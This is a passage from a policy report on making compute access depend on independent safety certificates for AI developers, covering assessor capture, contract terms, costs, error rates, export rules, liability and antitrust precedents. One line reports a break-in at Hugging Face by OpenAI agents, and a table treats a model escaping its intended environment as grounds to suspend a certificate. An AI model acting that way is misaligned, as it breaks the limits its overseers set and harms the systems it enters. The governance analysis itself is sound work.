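The inquiry was largely financially independent of OpenAI, since nobody's salary depended on the result, but it still required OpenAI's permission. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice when they needed more data, and the report improved considerably. A certifier needs a right to return without an invitation, and the pooled fund should pay for its computing. It could also analyze the transcripts on the premises with an openly available model from another developer, which would avoid relying on a model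 under investigation or sending the transcripts to a competitor.

*California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) linked the $400,000 to California's SB 813. That law bars independent verification organizations from depending on a developer for their operations, so the state's criteria should make clear whether free credits count as dependence.

### Safeguards while the assessor works

Rotation should apply to people as well as firms. In Gujarat, an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, but this did little good while the plant could choose the next firm. The factory study found that teams reported fewer violations when even one auditor had inspected the factory before. But a new team needs months to understand a developer. If each team has two specialists in every subject, one of each pair could be replaced every year, so that someone always knows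 where the weak points were. The drawback is that each specialist eventually learns several developers' secrets.

A ban on advising the same client should also cover other profitable services. Short and colleagues cite research showing that auditors are more lenient with a client when they have lucrative opportunities to sell it other services. For example, an audit firm might be less strict in a $1 million compute assessment if it also earned $3 million from the developer's other security audits.

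Published refusal rates are less useful in a small market. If an assessor with two clients reports a refusal rate of 50%, readers can nearly identify the client it refused. They may also learn little from a low rate. If 5% of company assessments deserve a refusal, the chance that six developers, assessed annually, all pass honestly for three years is 0.95¹⁸, or about 40%. The scheme owner should publish one figure for all assessors over several years, along with the number of faults they made developers correct before certification.

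An assessor also needs a protected right to report. In Desai's example, an evaluator finds a serious vulnerability and the developer responds by trying to narrow the scope. The assessor should be able to take such a dispute straight to the certifier and still receive its full fee. The assessors of Microsoft's GCC High told FedRAMP about their difficulties only in private, so a confidential channel is useful, but the certifier has to consider what assessors report through it when making its decision.

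### Signs of a captured assessor

The pattern of readings and the low price of audits in Gujarat were both signs of false reporting that a regulator could have noticed without visiting a plant. Auditors put 73% of their readings for chimney particles between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, but repeat checks found only 19% in that range. A made-up reading just under the limit saves the auditor the trouble of measuring and attracts less attention than a perfect one.

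None of the signs below proves that an assessor has gone easy on a client.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | What the scheme owner should check |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly every developer passes | Developers fixed their problems before applying | Faults the assessor asked them to correct |
| Results are often just inside the limit | Developers aim for the limit | Unannounced repeats of the tests |
| Reports on different developers share long passages | The scheme prescribes the wording | Interview notes and raw test results |
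| The fee is less than the work should cost | The assessor is trying to enter the market | Hours worked and tests performed |
| The scope shrinks after a bad finding | The removed part really was irrelevant | The original scope and the reason for the change |
| A developer switches assessors after a refusal | The first assessor lacked the right skills | The first assessor's findings |

A narrow scope can also make an honest assessor useless. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much.

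A developer switching assessors is the easiest sign to act on. The scheme owner could keep a confidential log of every application, including withdrawn ones, and give the new assessor the previous assessor's findings. The developer could still get a second opinion, but the new assessor would have to explain any disagreement with those findings in writing.

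## Using the certificate to release or withhold compute

A certificate has no effect until a compute provider acts on it. The closest any provider seems to have come to setting conditions on compute is a post by Elon Musk. *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (Axios, 2026) reports that SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, agreed in May 2026 to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data centre, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Musk wrote that SpaceX would supply AI companies "taking the right steps to ensure it is good for humanity", and reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if their AI harmed humanity.

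SpaceX's press release didn't mention this right, and Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the contract did. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, presumed that Musk himself would decide what counts as harm, and saw this as a new supply risk for Anthropic. A workable condition has to specify in advance who decides, on what evidence, and how long the developer has to respond.

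### From the contract to the chips

With a certificate to rely on, the provider could follow five steps:

1. The contract forbids training runs above a set size without a valid certificate. It names the scheme, the minimum assurance level and what happens if the certificate lapses.
2. When a customer reserves enough chips to exceed that size, the provider asks for a certificate or a written statement that the customer plans no such run.
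3. The provider looks up the company certificate in the scheme's public register, and the run itself with a code from the developer. It also checks that the certifier is still accredited.
4. It compares the name, dates, number of chips and assurance level with the order.
5. It releases, limits or withholds the chips. It looks up the certificate again on the day the run starts and every month after that.

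Egan and Heim wanted to set the trigger in total operations, which providers can work out from the chip-hours they bill. Suppose the trigger is 10^26 operations and the customer runs H100 chips at 34% of a peak of 10^15 operations a second:

10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.34 × 3,600) ≈ 82 million chip-hours

A developer that reached 50% utilisation would need only about 56 million H100-hours, so a contract might require a certificate at 50 million to cover developers at that utilisation or lower. A customer with 100,000 H100s would use 50 million H100-hours in about three weeks. The provider should therefore ask for the certificate when the customer reserves the chips, rather than waiting for billed usage to reach the limit.

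Newer chips perform more operations an hour, so the scheme owner would have to publish a lower limit for each new type. Egan and Heim also wanted regular reviews of the threshold to keep up with more efficient training.

Some customers with very large orders won't be training a large model. Anthropic turned to SpaceX for chips after demand for its models grew far faster than it planned, so it needed them at least partly to answer users' questions. A condition on training wouldn't apply to that use, but the same chips could train a model a month later. Heim and colleagues suggest that such a customer could give the provider enough information to show, for example, that it had trained several small models instead of one large one. The provider would check this against its own usage data. Where a contract like CoreWeave's with OpenAI prevents the provider from doing so, the certifier could do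 the check.

The contract should also put each large run in its own account. Heim and colleagues found that providers can easily cut off a whole account, but not one model. If a developer trained a new model and served the public from the same account, cutting off the account to stop the run would also stop the public service.

### What each result means for the provider

The certifier needs at least five possible results, but the provider needs little more than "valid" and "not valid". The periods in this table are suggestions. The appeal panel consists of people who took no part in the original decision.

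| Certificate | What the provider sees | What the provider does | Notice to the developer | Appeal | Who may override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | "Valid" | Releases the chips | None needed | To the scheme owner, if the provider still refuses | A senior officer of the provider, who must give the scheme owner a reason |
| Conditional | "Valid", with a limit on chip-hours | Releases chips up to the limit | The condition and its deadline, in writing | To the appeal panel, against the condition | The certifier, once the developer meets the condition |
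| Expired | "Not valid" | Starts no new run; gives a run in progress 14 days | Reminders 90 and 30 days before | None; the developer applies for renewal | The scheme owner, for 30 days, if the certifier caused the delay |
| Suspended | "Not valid", with a date to act by | Pauses the run on that date | 72 hours, or none if a theft is under way | Decision within 10 days, during the pause | The appeal panel |
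| Refused | "Not valid" | Withholds the chips for that run | Written reasons | Decision within 21 days | The appeal panel |

A conditional certificate could enforce a promise to test the model partway through training. A run on 60,000 chips for 90 days uses about 130 million chip-hours. If the developer has promised to test for dangerous abilities after one-fifth of the training, the certifier could set the first limit at 26 million chip-hours and raise it when the assessor confirms an acceptable result. The provider would only need its own usage records to enforce the limit.

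Nobody at the provider should be able to release chips on an invalid certificate, because the provider earns money from the release. But the provider should be able to refuse a valid certificate, since it may know something the certifier doesn't, such as that the run is twice its certified size. Requiring it to give the scheme owner a reason, much as agencies must notify FedRAMP, would leave a record if it kept delaying a rival.

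However, a provider with a short contract can withdraw compute without a safety reason. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that SpaceX's deal with Anthropic runs for 180 days and lets either side leave on 90 days' notice. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* points out that SpaceX can therefore take back the chips if xAI needs them for Grok, its own model. A compute condition could stop SpaceX from using safety as a pretext for ending the deal, but SpaceX could still end it for commercial reasons.

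Heim and colleagues list milder measures than cutting off all compute, including slower access, fewer chips and fines. A developer that regularly saves copies of its model during training can resume from the latest one after a pause, so it needn't lose much work.

A provider could also let a developer without a certificate use its chips in separate blocks of 2,000, with the fast links between blocks turned off. Each block could run small experiments or answer users' questions, but would take almost three years to reach 50 million chip-hours. The provider wouldn't have to inspect the developer's work, but the method would fail if the developer learned to train one model over the remaining slower links between blocks.

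### Events that end a certificate early

A certificate can become wrong long before it expires. Some of the events below should void it at once, while others need a quick investigation first.

| Event | Who would probably notice | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The run exceeds its certified size by more than 10%, or moves to another site | Provider | Run supplement void until the certifier amends it |
| The developer skips a promised test, or keeps training after a result that required a pause | Assessor | Run supplement void |
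| The developer gave false evidence or hid a model | Assessor or an employee | Company certificate void |
| Someone steals the weights or breaks into the systems that hold them | Developer or provider | Suspension until the developer repairs the weakness |
| A model gets out of the environment it was supposed to stay in | Developer | Review within a week; suspension if the safeguards failed |
| The person who can stop the run leaves without a successor | Developer | Suspension after seven days |
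| Another company buys the developer | Anyone | Review within 30 days |
| The certifier loses its accreditation | Accreditation body | 60 days for another certifier to review the file |

A change of ownership such as SpaceX's purchase of xAI needs a review, because a new owner can replace the managers who can stop a run. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents in July 2026 would also have triggered one.

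If every reported break-in led to weeks without chips, developers would have a strong reason not to report incidents that only they can see. A developer that reports an incident within, say, 72 hours should therefore keep its chips while the incident is reviewed, unless the danger is continuing. A developer that conceals an incident should lose its certificate.

### What a delay costs

Suppose a developer reserves 100,000 chips and the provider holds them back because the certificate isn't ready. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, each idle day costs

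100,000 × 24 × $3 = $7.2 million

and a ten-day hold costs $72 million. Prices for newer chips are now much higher. Ornn and SemiAnalysis, which both track rental prices, put Nvidia's B200 at $8.92 and $6.62 an hour in early December 2026, up from $6.38 and $5.52 three months before, as Сизов reported in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (2026).

| Price per chip-hour | One idle day | Ten idle days |
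|---|---|---|
| $3.00 (assumed) | $7.2 million | $72 million |
| $6.62 (B200, SemiAnalysis) | $15.9 million | $159 million |
| $8.92 (B200, Ornn) | $21.4 million | $214 million |

These are market indexes, and a customer that wants 100,000 chips would negotiate its own price. But the higher figures seem realistic for a deal of this size. Anthropic reportedly pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, according to Quartz. If that covers only the 220,000 chips in Colossus 1, it comes to about $7.90 per chip-hour. The payment may cover more chips, which would make the hourly price lower.

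Older chips cost less. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists contract prices of $2.10 to $2.70 an hour for an H100 in April 2026, so leaving 100,000 of them idle for ten days would cost roughly $50 million to $65 million.

The contract should say who bears this cost. A fair arrangement would have the developer pay the rent if it applied late or did not meet the certifier's requirements, and the provider waive the rent if it withheld chips despite a valid certificate. The provider may be able to rent the idle chips to someone else for a few days. This would have been easy in the spring of 2026, since SemiAnalysis marked H100s without a long contract as sold out from February to April.

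Avoiding the delay is much cheaper than sharing it. Suppose the developer's reservation starts on 1 March 2028 and it has never held a certificate. At the pace assumed for Example Labs and the others, the company assessment takes 13 weeks and the run supplement two. Allow the certifier two weeks to decide:

13 + 2 + 2 = 17 weeks

Four more weeks to correct faults and three for an appeal bring the total to 24 weeks, so the assessment should begin by 15 September 2027. If the assessor wants six months of access records by the end of its 13 weeks, the developer must start keeping them in mid-June, more than eight months before the chips become available.

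If the developer instead called the assessor on the day its reservation began, the chips would stand idle for at least 119 days. That would cost about $857 million at $3 per chip-hour and $1.9 billion at $6.62. No developer would accept this, and few providers would enforce it, so a badly timed assessment would probably end in a waiver.

A developer can't always know eight months ahead that it will need chips. For example, SpaceX promised Anthropic all of Colossus 1 within the month. To accept such an offer for training, a developer needs a current company certificate at all times, so that only the supplement and the certifier's decision remain. These two steps still take four weeks on the schedule above, but the certifier might offer a faster decision when nothing else about the company has changed.

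### How often the decision would be wrong

Even a punctual certifier will make mistakes. There is no record yet from which to estimate how many, so the figures in this example are all assumptions. It assumes that 1,000 developers apply, that 20% fall short of the scheme's requirements, and that the assessor wrongly refuses 5% of the sound applicants. The 20% is higher than the 5% assumed earlier for serious flaws because it includes smaller failures.

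| | Assessor catches 70% of those that fall short | Assessor catches 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Fall short and get a certificate | 60 | 160 |
| Fall short and get a refusal | 140 | 40 |
| Sound and get a certificate | 760 | 760 |
| Sound and get a refusal | 40 | 40 |
| Certified developers that fall short | 60 ÷ 820 ≈ 7% | 160 ÷ 920 ≈ 17% |
| Refusals that are mistaken | 40 ÷ 180 ≈ 22% | 40 ÷ 80 = 50% |

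The weak assessor hardly helps. If a provider accepted every developer without assessment, 20% of those it supplied would fall short, and the weak assessor reduces this only to 17%. Half of its refusals are mistakes, so developers would be right to distrust them. Yet its overall refusal rate of 8% wouldn't look suspicious, so a scheme owner would need the repeat checks and planted flaws to tell the two assessors apart.

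Percentages of 1,000 can also make the problem look smaller than it is for a provider with six customers. With the better assessor, each applicant has a 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% chance of falling short and still getting a certificate. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that this happens to at least one of six is

1 − 0.94⁶ ≈ 31%

With the weak assessor, the figure is about 65%. A provider should therefore expect that a developer it supplies may hold a mistaken certificate, and should keep watching for events that would void the certificate.

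A developer that fails might apply again. If the better assessor's two assessments were independent, a developer that had changed nothing would have a 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 51% chance of passing within two attempts. The certifier should accept a new application only if the developer shows what it has corrected or successfully challenges the original finding.

Mistaken refusals are expensive mainly when they come late. A 21-day appeal while 100,000 chips stand idle would cost about $334 million at $6.62 per chip per hour. Under these assumptions, 4% of all applicants would get a mistaken refusal, so the expected cost would be roughly $13 million per application. If the developer has applied 24 weeks ahead, the appeal is over before the rent starts. Early applications would also let the certifier be stricter, since it could ask for better evidence without leaving chips idle at $16 million a day.

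### Developers the condition doesn't reach

Certificates can control access to compute only when the developer rents its chips. Anthropic rents Colossus 1, but xAI uses Colossus 2, which belongs to its parent company, SpaceX. If SpaceX turned Musk's post into a strict contract term, the term would bind Anthropic but not xAI, and Musk would have to enforce any similar rule against himself. SpaceX signed the White House accord, so an outside auditor should eventually examine xAI's controls, but a bad report wouldn't cut off xAI's compute.

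When Google, Microsoft and Amazon train their own models, each is both the compute provider and the developer. Each could treat its model team as an internal customer and have the data-centre division check the team's certificate before releasing chips, but the head of that division can't easily refuse the chief executive.

Outside customers could help ensure that a compute provider holds its own AI developers to the conditions it sets for others. For example, Anthropic could accept Google's compute condition only as long as Gemini's developers also met it. Anthropic would have a commercial reason to check the public register, which would show whether Google held a company certificate. The register wouldn't list the supplements for individual runs, so the certifier would have to confirm that Google had obtained them.

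A developer that does rent can move to a provider that doesn't ask for a certificate, so a provider that is alone in requiring one could lose large orders. At $6.62 per chip-hour, an order for 100,000 chips for 90 days is worth about $1.4 billion. Moving is harder when chips are scarce, as they were in the spring of 2026, when H100s were sold out.

By late November the market showed signs of loosening. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that Anthropic was handing back chips and that SpaceX had cut the rent on its Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, by more than a quarter. New US restrictions on Chinese customers also freed some capacity. Сизов reported that the head of General Compute, a smaller provider, estimated that perhaps one gigawatt would return to the market. Based on Colossus 1, which has about 220,000 chips for 300 megawatts, a gigawatt might be some 700,000 chips,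 though probably scattered across many sites. The price indexes hadn't fallen by early December, so chips still weren't plentiful.

A developer without a certificate might not need another provider, because it could rent servers from another AI developer. *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*, an article in The Information, cites brokers who said that some AI start-ups had quietly begun looking for ways to shed surplus servers. A provider can prevent this by forbidding customers to sublet more than the trigger amount unless the new tenant meets the same condition.

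Compute abroad is harder to regulate, but the United States controls some of it, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. It now also requires a licence to export such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for some buyers headquartered in the United States.

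The Commerce Department's export agency, BIS (2026), said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. The rule applies according to who the customer is, so an American developer that failed a safety assessment at home could still rent chips in Malaysia without breaking these provisions.

Export law offers a model for a safety condition. A January 2026 rule allowed case-by-case review of sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China only if exporters met several requirements. According to Baker McKenzie, these included certification that there were enough chips for American buyers, third-party testing in the United States, and safeguards against unauthorised remote use. The importer also had to vet its own customers, according to Morgan Lewis (2026). A licence for a large foreign data centre could similarly require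 its operator to check safety certificates.

Enforcement would be difficult. Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, accessed restricted Nvidia chips through AWS. Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* says this became known only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents. If customers can get past restrictions based on their identity, restrictions based on their safety practices will be even harder to enforce in a foreign data centre.

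### Common terms, a legal duty or an internal rule

Providers and lawmakers have three main remedies, and none of them covers every case.

| Case | Common terms among providers | Legal duty | Same certificate for internal customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer with its own data centres, such as xAI | No effect | Covered, if the duty falls on the developer | Covered only if the company volunteers |
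| Hyperscaler training its own model | No effect | Covered, if the duty falls on the developer | Covered, if outsiders can check |
| Developer that changes provider | Covered among the providers that take part | Covered within the country | No effect |
| Compute abroad | Covered at the foreign sites of providers that take part | Partly covered, through export licences | Covered at the company's own foreign sites |

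Common terms among providers would be the quickest way to stop developers from switching. If the five largest providers all used the same clause, few others could supply a developer with 100,000 connected chips. But smaller providers would gain customers by staying out, and such an agreement may count as a joint refusal to supply under competition law.

A legal duty has the widest reach if it applies to developers as well as providers. A law that only required cloud companies to check certificates would miss developers that train in their own data centres, as xAI does in Colossus 2, and give others a reason to build their own. The discussion draft from Obernolte and Trahan avoids this by requiring audits of large developers wherever they train. Congress could also require providers to withhold chips from developers that can't show their audit, which would make evasion harder without requiring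 providers to assess developers themselves.

Another possibility is to put the condition on chip sales. Egan and Heim mention a proposal by Mustafa Suleyman, then the head of the AI company Inflection, to limit sales of the most advanced American chips to buyers that accept minimum standards. This would cover developers that own their data centres. But a seller can't take chips back when a certificate lapses, whereas a provider can cut off rented compute at any time. The seller could only refuse the next order, which still matters to a developer that needs new chips every year.

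The internal rule covers the fewest companies but is the easiest to start. Google or Amazon could apply it to its own model team without a new law, an agreement with competitors, or the loss of a customer. Anthropic and OpenAI would also find it harder to object if the same company later asked them for a certificate.

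## Liability and competition law

Some certified developers will cause harm, and their victims could sue anyone who vouched for the developer or supplied its chips for compensation. Some developers without a certificate will lose a great deal of money because they can't get chips. They could also sue, and might accuse the providers of jointly shutting them out of the market, which competition law can forbid.

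### Whom the victims could sue

Suppose Example Labs' assessor overlooks a contractor's account that can copy the model weights. A thief uses the account to steal the model, removes its safeguards and attacks the computers of several hospitals. Some patients die, and the hospitals lose money.

| Defendant | Likely claim | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Example Labs | It guarded the weights carelessly | A criminal caused the harm, so the victims must show that the theft was foreseeable |
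| Assessor or certifier | It missed the account | It had no contract with the victims, and the scheme may not have required the check |
| Compute provider | It released chips on a certificate it knew was void | Sellers usually don't answer for what their customers do |
| Accreditation body | It accredited an incompetent assessor | It never examined Example Labs |

Example Labs is the obvious defendant, but it may not have enough money to pay everyone. The victims would then look to the others.

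A valid certificate from an accredited certifier would help the provider show that it had taken reasonable care. Its lawyers might still prefer not to ask for certificates, because American law can hold a company liable for carelessly performing a safety check that it volunteered to do. This fairly narrow rule covers physical harm, and the victims must show that the careless check increased the danger, that someone relied on the check, or that the company had taken over another's duty to the victims. A provider can reduce its risk of liability by promising only to look up the certificate and compare it with the order.

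The accreditation body is the least likely to pay damages. A public one would have extra protection. California, for example, generally shields its agencies from claims over discretionary licensing decisions.

### The certifier of the PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind. Hundreds of thousands of women received its implants. EU rules required an outside certifier to approve PIP's quality system, and PIP hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland. TÜV visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. It never read the company's business records or had the implants examined.

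Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed after the French authorities exposed the fraud in 2010. PIP had become insolvent, so she sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown TÜV that PIP wasn't using an approved silicone.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's highest court what the rules had required of TÜV. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) held that TÜV had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read business records. But if a certifier had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations, including deciding whether the certificate could stand.

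The judges also held that the certifier's purpose was to protect patients, but that national law governs when a careless certifier must compensate those patients. Palmer and Campbell (2017), in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, wrote that the ruling sent the question of direct liability "firmly back to the national courts".

Those courts disagreed. In June 2017 the German federal court rejected Schmitt's claim because nothing had alerted TÜV to the fraud. In a health insurer's case in 2020, the same court held that a certifier could in principle owe patients compensation, and told a lower court to re-examine the facts.

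A commercial court in Toulon, France, found TÜV liable in 2013, and an appeal court reversed that decision in 2015. France's highest civil court set the reversal aside in 2018, and the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV negligent in 2021. In a separate case in January 2017, the Toulon court ordered TÜV to pay 20,000 women €3,000 each, or €60 million in total.

The women and TÜV therefore spent years arguing about what a certifier should have checked. A compute scheme can settle much of this in advance by listing the assessor's duties. The invoices in the PIP case resemble a compute provider's bills, which can reveal a hidden training run. If the scheme required the assessor to compare those bills with the developer's records, an assessor that didn't would have little defence. The EU has since tightened its rules, and its 2017 regulation on medical devices requires certifiers to carry liability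 insurance and make an unannounced visit at least every five years.

### When an American auditor must pay someone who relied on it

In the United States, a client can sue its auditor for breach of contract. Other people who lost money by relying on a careless audit have a harder time suing the auditor, and the rules differ between states.

New York is among the strictest states in limiting when third parties can sue auditors for negligence. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), an accounting firm had certified a rubber importer's accounts and supplied 32 copies of its report, without noticing that the importer was insolvent. A lender relied on the report and lost its money. New York's highest court ruled that the lender could not recover for negligence alone, though it might for fraud. Judge Cardozo feared that any other rule would expose auditors to unlimited claims from unknown people. Since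 1985, a third party suing for negligence in New York has had to show that the auditor knew who would rely on its work and for what purpose, and did something that linked it directly to that party.

Many other states let a limited group recover if the auditor knew its client would show them the report for a particular kind of transaction. California adopted a version of this rule in *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992). A few states have allowed claims by anyone whose reliance the auditor could have foreseen.

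A compute provider would have a good chance of winning a claim under the California rule because the certifier issues the certificate to help providers decide whether to release chips. In New York, the certifier's answer to the provider's status check might count as the direct link. But the provider would also have to prove a loss, which could be hard because it has usually received its rent. An investor who only saw the developer's name in the public register would have a much weaker claim.

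Courts are more willing to allow claims for physical injury. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman slipped in new shoes that carried *Good Housekeeping* magazine's seal. A California appeals court let her sue the publisher, which had neither made nor sold the shoes, for negligent misrepresentation. The hospital patients would find such a claim harder to make because they never saw Example Labs' certificate. They would probably have to argue that the assessor had performed a safety check carelessly and that the provider had relied on it.

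Even a successful claim may recover little. Suppose the attacks cause $5 billion of harm and a court orders the certifier to pay a tenth of that, $500 million. If the certifier has only $20 million in assets and insurance, the victims get 4% of what it owes them.

This also limits how much lawsuits can deter careless work. If one certificate in 1,000 led to such a judgment, the expected harm for which the certifier is responsible would be

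0.001 × $500 million = $500,000

for each certificate, or half the assumed $1 million fee for a company assessment. But a certifier that can lose at most $20 million has an expected cost of only $20,000. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, and the insurer would have its own reason to look closely at the certifier's work.

### Legal protection for certified developers

A developer might accept certification more readily if it offered some protection in court. California's SB 813 originally offered this protection. The first version of the bill to deal with AI made certification an affirmative defence, according to the bill's history on CalMatters' Digital Democracy site. A developer could defeat a claim for personal injury or property damage by showing that its model was certified when the injury happened.

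Lawmakers then weakened the defence to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could rebut with evidence. Later they removed the presumption too. Under the enacted law, an audit to a standard the state has identified is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A jury can give the audit some weight and still find the developer liable.

The California provision adds little to what American courts generally do already, since they treat compliance with a safety standard as evidence of care but not proof of it. A private compute certificate would fall outside the provision unless it used one of the standards California identifies. An audit can also hurt the developer, because if the report describes a weakness that the developer never repaired, victims can use the report to show that the developer knew about it.

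Supporters of legal protection argue that voluntary certification needs an incentive. Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, described the bill as a way to align legal risk with business incentives, according to a California Senate floor analysis from January 2026. By then the bill no longer contained the presumption, and the trade group TechNet complained that the bill "lacks clear incentives". Developers might also invest more in safety if they knew in advance what a court would accept.

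However, a mistaken certificate could deprive injured people of compensation. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, even the better assessor certified 60 developers that fell short, and the weak one certified 160. A complete defence would protect all of these developers, so a careless developer would have even more reason to look for a weak assessor. A rebuttable presumption would protect them less, but victims would need evidence to overcome it, and most of that evidence would be in a confidential file.

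A presumption can also make trials longer. The Senate analysis repeated a warning that a presumption might encourage new claims and complicate cases, costing the courts about $10,500 in staff time for each eight-hour day.

A compute condition doesn't need to offer legal protection as an incentive, because the developer already gets chips in return for its certificate. If lawmakers want to offer protection anyway, it should be rebuttable, and a developer that withheld evidence from its assessor should lose it. A court should also be able to give the victims' lawyers access to the assessment file under a confidentiality order.

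### The burner without a seal

Competition law matters most when several providers impose the same condition. The main US law on such agreements, Section 1 of the Sherman Act, forbids those that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that proves such an agreement harmed its business can recover three times its losses. Courts treat some agreements as automatically illegal, or "per se" violations. They judge the rest under the "rule of reason", by examining how each agreement affects competition.

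In *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas Light & Coke Co.* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a condition much like the one compute providers might impose. The American Gas Association tested gas burners in its laboratories and gave a seal of approval to those that passed. Radiant Burners submitted a burner twice and did not get the seal either time.

In its complaint, Radiant alleged that its burner was safer and more efficient than burners with the seal, and just as durable. It also alleged that the tests had no objective standards and that some of its competitors influenced them, so the association could decide "arbitrarily and capriciously". Two gas distributors, Peoples Gas and Northern, then refused to supply gas for burners without the seal. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's summary of the complaint, customers would not buy burners they could not get gas for, so Radiant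 was effectively out of the market.

Radiant sued the association and ten of its members. The trial court dismissed the case, and the appeals court affirmed because it saw no per se violation and thought Radiant had to show harm to the wider public. The Supreme Court reversed, relying on *Klor's v. Broadway-Hale Stores*, a case from two years earlier in which a shop accused appliance makers and a larger rival of conspiring to deny it goods. The Court held that the alleged joint refusal to provide gas was a restraint the Sherman Act forbids, even though it shut out only one manufacturer.

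The Court decided only that Radiant's lawsuit could continue, not that the tests were unfair or that the gas companies had conspired. But compute is uncomfortably similar. A developer can't operate without chips, just as a burner can't operate without gas, and Google both sells chips and competes with the developers that rent them.

The Supreme Court has since become less willing to condemn joint refusals automatically. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), it looked at whether the group had market power or controlled something its competitors needed. This test may not help the largest compute providers, because few other companies can supply 100,000 connected chips.

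A company that decides on its own to rely on a certificate is in a safer position. In *Roofire Alarm Company v. Royal Indemnity Co*, a fire alarm manufacturer accused an insurer of acting together with Underwriters' Laboratories, a product tester. The manufacturer lost without a trial, and an appeals court upheld the result in 1963.

### A rival on the standards committee

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) writes boiler safety codes that most American states have made law. In the mid-1960s, a company called Hydrolevel began selling a device that shuts off a boiler's fuel when the water gets too low. Its device acted after a short delay. McDonnell & Miller, which dominated this market, lost an important customer to Hydrolevel in 1971.

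John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted the relevant part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman and planned a letter asking ASME whether a device with a delay complied with the code. ASME's staff passed the letter to the same chairman, who wrote an answer that cast doubt on the safety of such devices. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then used the answer to persuade customers that Hydrolevel's product violated the code.

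Hydrolevel sued, and a jury awarded it $3.3 million before the damages were tripled. ASME argued that it had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that ASME was liable anyway, because its volunteers had appeared to act with its authority. The majority thought liability would encourage standards bodies to prevent such abuse.

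An interpretation of the boiler code harmed Hydrolevel, although the code itself did not change. A compute scheme would be vulnerable in the same way. An engineer from Google might interpret a vague rule on biological weapons tests so that Anthropic's method failed, while the published standard looked as fair as before.

### Safeguards for a compute condition

These two cases support most of the safeguards that a scheme would need. A third, *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), supports another. Steel pipe manufacturers had recruited 230 people to join a fire safety association and vote against plastic pipes for electrical wiring. The Supreme Court refused to treat this as protected political activity.

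| Safeguard | What happened or allegedly happened without it | Rule for the compute scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Radiant Burners faced tests without objective standards | Publish the requirements and pass marks, but keep the test questions secret |
| No rivals in individual cases | James helped obtain a ruling against his competitor | Developers' and providers' engineers may advise on the standard, but not interpret it or decide on a certificate |
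| Balanced voting | Steel companies packed a meeting | No industry may hold a majority |
| Independent appeal | James helped draft the reply when Hydrolevel complained | People with no ties to either side reconsider the decision |
| Independent adoption | Gas distributors jointly refused to supply Radiant | Each provider decides alone whether to require the certificate |

Independent adoption by each provider is the hardest kind for a scheme to achieve. Identical contract terms don't prove an agreement, because five providers may separately conclude that the same certificate is useful. But if they discussed the terms at a meeting and all adopted them that week, a court could infer that they had agreed. The scheme owner could also become a go-between if it told each provider what the others were planning.

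The scheme owner should therefore publish a model clause and let each provider decide whether to use it. Each provider should record its own reasons, choose its own minimum assurance level and remain free to drop the condition. Providers should not tell competitors which developers they have refused. This independence makes the condition less effective, since a developer could look for the provider with the lowest requirements. A law requiring every provider to check certificates would avoid this trade-off, because the providers would be obeying the law instead of an agreement among themselves.

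A 2004 US law gives standards bodies limited antitrust protection. If a qualifying body notifies the federal competition authorities of its work, courts judge that work under the rule of reason and generally limit damages to the actual loss. To qualify, the body needs openness, balanced interests, due process, appeals and consensus, much like the safeguards in the table. The law doesn't protect the companies that take part, so providers that agreed with each other to refuse service would still face triple damages.

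### The 2026 dispute over an exemption

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had made an illegal agreement, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

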